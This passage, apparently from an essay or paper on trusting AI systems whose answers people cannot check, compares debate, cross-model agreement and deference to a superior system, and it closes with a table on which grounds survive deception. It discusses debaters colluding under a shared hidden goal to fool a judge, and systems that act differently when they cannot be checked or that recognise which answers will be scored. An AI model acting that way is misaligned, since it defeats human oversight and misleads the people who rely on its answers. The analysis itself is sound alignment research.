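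Debate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. In the experiments by Carro and Kenton and their colleagues, both debaters were versions of the same model. Rewarding only the winner gives them a reason to disagree during training, but if they shared a hidden goal, each might do better by not exposing the other's lies. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Interactional opacity would make such cooperation harder to notice.

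### Agreement between separately built systems

The officials could instead ask systems from several companies the same question and see whether they agree, much as Ross proposes for opaque models. If the systems shared even some of their errors, their agreement would be weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

Suppose each system is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and half of those errors come from a source they all share, such as a misconception common in their training data. They will then all be wrong together on at least 5% of questions, however many systems are added. Adding systems only makes unanimous errors from other sources rarer.

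Real systems probably share errors, since they learn from overlapping data by similar methods. *Great Models Think Alike* reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable. If that continues, agreement between models will be weakest as evidence where people most need it. The copies of Claude in Anthropic's experiment also quickly settled on similar ideas unless the researchers gave each a different starting point, although copies of one model should be more alike than models from different companies.

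Pooling judgements helped people more than AI in Carro and colleagues' study. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave confident voters more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of their methods for combining three or seven AI judges significantly improved accuracy. When the AI judges were all copies of one model, those that began with the right answer but were in the minority gave it up more often than those that began with the wrong one. This pattern reversed when the panel included different models, so diversity seems to matter. However, the researchers told the judges to hold certain beliefs, so the study does not measure how often models naturally make the same mistakes.

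People can estimate how often AI systems make the same errors only on questions whose answers people already know. When the systems agree on other questions, people cannot tell whether their shared answer is correct.

### Deferring to a superior system

Perhaps people should treat an impressive enough system as they treat an expert. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasons. The main argument for such deference rests on track records. Suppose a doctor is right in about 80% of cases and a program in about 95%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the program is right about five times in six, so a doctor who often overrules it will make more mistakes than one who defers to it.

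Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects complete replacement. An AI system may lack information that its user has and, as Dykstra also notes, it seldom shows when it is unsure. Experts who always defer may also lose the skills they would need to notice a failure. Lange therefore treats a system's output as a strong reason to be weighed with others. Users should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four conditions applies:

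- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has relevant reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

These conditions are sensible for a program that reads medical images, which Lange thinks can come close to deserving deference. They are much harder to apply to a system far more capable than its users.

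If nobody can check a system's answers to a type of question, nobody has validated the system on that type. The first condition then always applies, and the officials should not defer. They could define the area more broadly, for example as "AI research", and point to the system's successes on questions that people can check. But they would then be assuming that the system is equally reliable on the rest, which is what they wanted to find out.

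The other conditions depend on people noticing problems. A lack of known errors means little if people could not recognise an error. They can see that another system disagrees, but they cannot tell whether it is comparably reliable. If the officials ask whether the system considered some fact they know, they may be unable to tell whether its reply is sound. Lange concludes that few current systems easily meet the requirements. His account almost rules out deferring to answers that nobody can check.

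### The case that no ground is enough

Someone who thinks that none of these grounds can warrant trust may argue as follows:

1. People learn how well any detector, training method or debate works by trying it on questions whose answers they know or will learn.
2. To trust a system on other questions, they must assume that it behaves the same way there.
3. No result on the first kind of question can establish that assumption, and a deceptive system would have a reason to make it false.
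4. Every ground depends on the assumption, so combining them does not remove the risk. If there is a 5% chance that it is false, then five methods leave the same 5% as one.

A system trained on human approval might behave differently where people cannot catch its mistakes, so the usual reasons for expecting the future to resemble the past are weaker for such a system. All learning from experience goes beyond the observed cases. Astronomers came to trust their telescopes this way, but the planets they studied did not change their appearance because nobody could visit them.

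A better reply is that researchers can test the assumption. They can choose questions that experts can answer but the judges cannot, as Carro and colleagues did. They can also record a system's answers to open questions and compare them with what people discover years later. If systems repeatedly proved honest about things nobody could check at the time, that would be evidence that they don't behave differently when people can't check their answers. The sceptic can answer that such evidence always concerns older and weaker systems, and that a capable system might distinguish questions that experts can answer from questions that nobody can.

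The sceptical argument is convincing for contracts that require a system to be right or honest even where no one could detect a failure, and where one failure would be disastrous. The officials should not approve the training method based on the analysis and these grounds. The argument is much weaker for modest contracts. If a system only suggests which of 50 experiments to run first, a good record on earlier suggestions is reason enough to follow it, because a bad suggestion wastes some time and people will discover the mistake when they run the experiment.

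The grounds also differ in how well they protect against deception. Only random checks with known odds protect people no matter what the system does, and these checks work only for questions with the right structure.

| Ground | Intrinsic or extrinsic | What people still have to understand | Does it hold if the system may be deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for one property | Intrinsic, but trust in the detector is extrinsic | What a sign of the property looks like | Partly, since unfamiliar deception may escape the detector |
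| Record on questions that events settle | Extrinsic | Which open questions resemble the settled ones | No, if the system can tell which answers people will score |
| Extrapolation from easier questions | Extrinsic | The easier questions, well enough to judge answers to them | No, since training may teach it only to satisfy its judges |
| Random checks with known odds | Neither, since they support an answer rather than a system | How to carry out each check, and why it would expose an error | Yes, if the odds are correct |
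| Debate | Extrinsic, though it can also supply reasons for an answer | The point on which the debate finally turns | Only if the opponent exposes the deception |
| Agreement between systems | Extrinsic | What the systems have in common | Only if they do not deceive in the same way |
| Deference to a superior system | Extrinsic | Where people have validated the system, and what it may have missed | No, because deception could hide the reasons to stop deferring |
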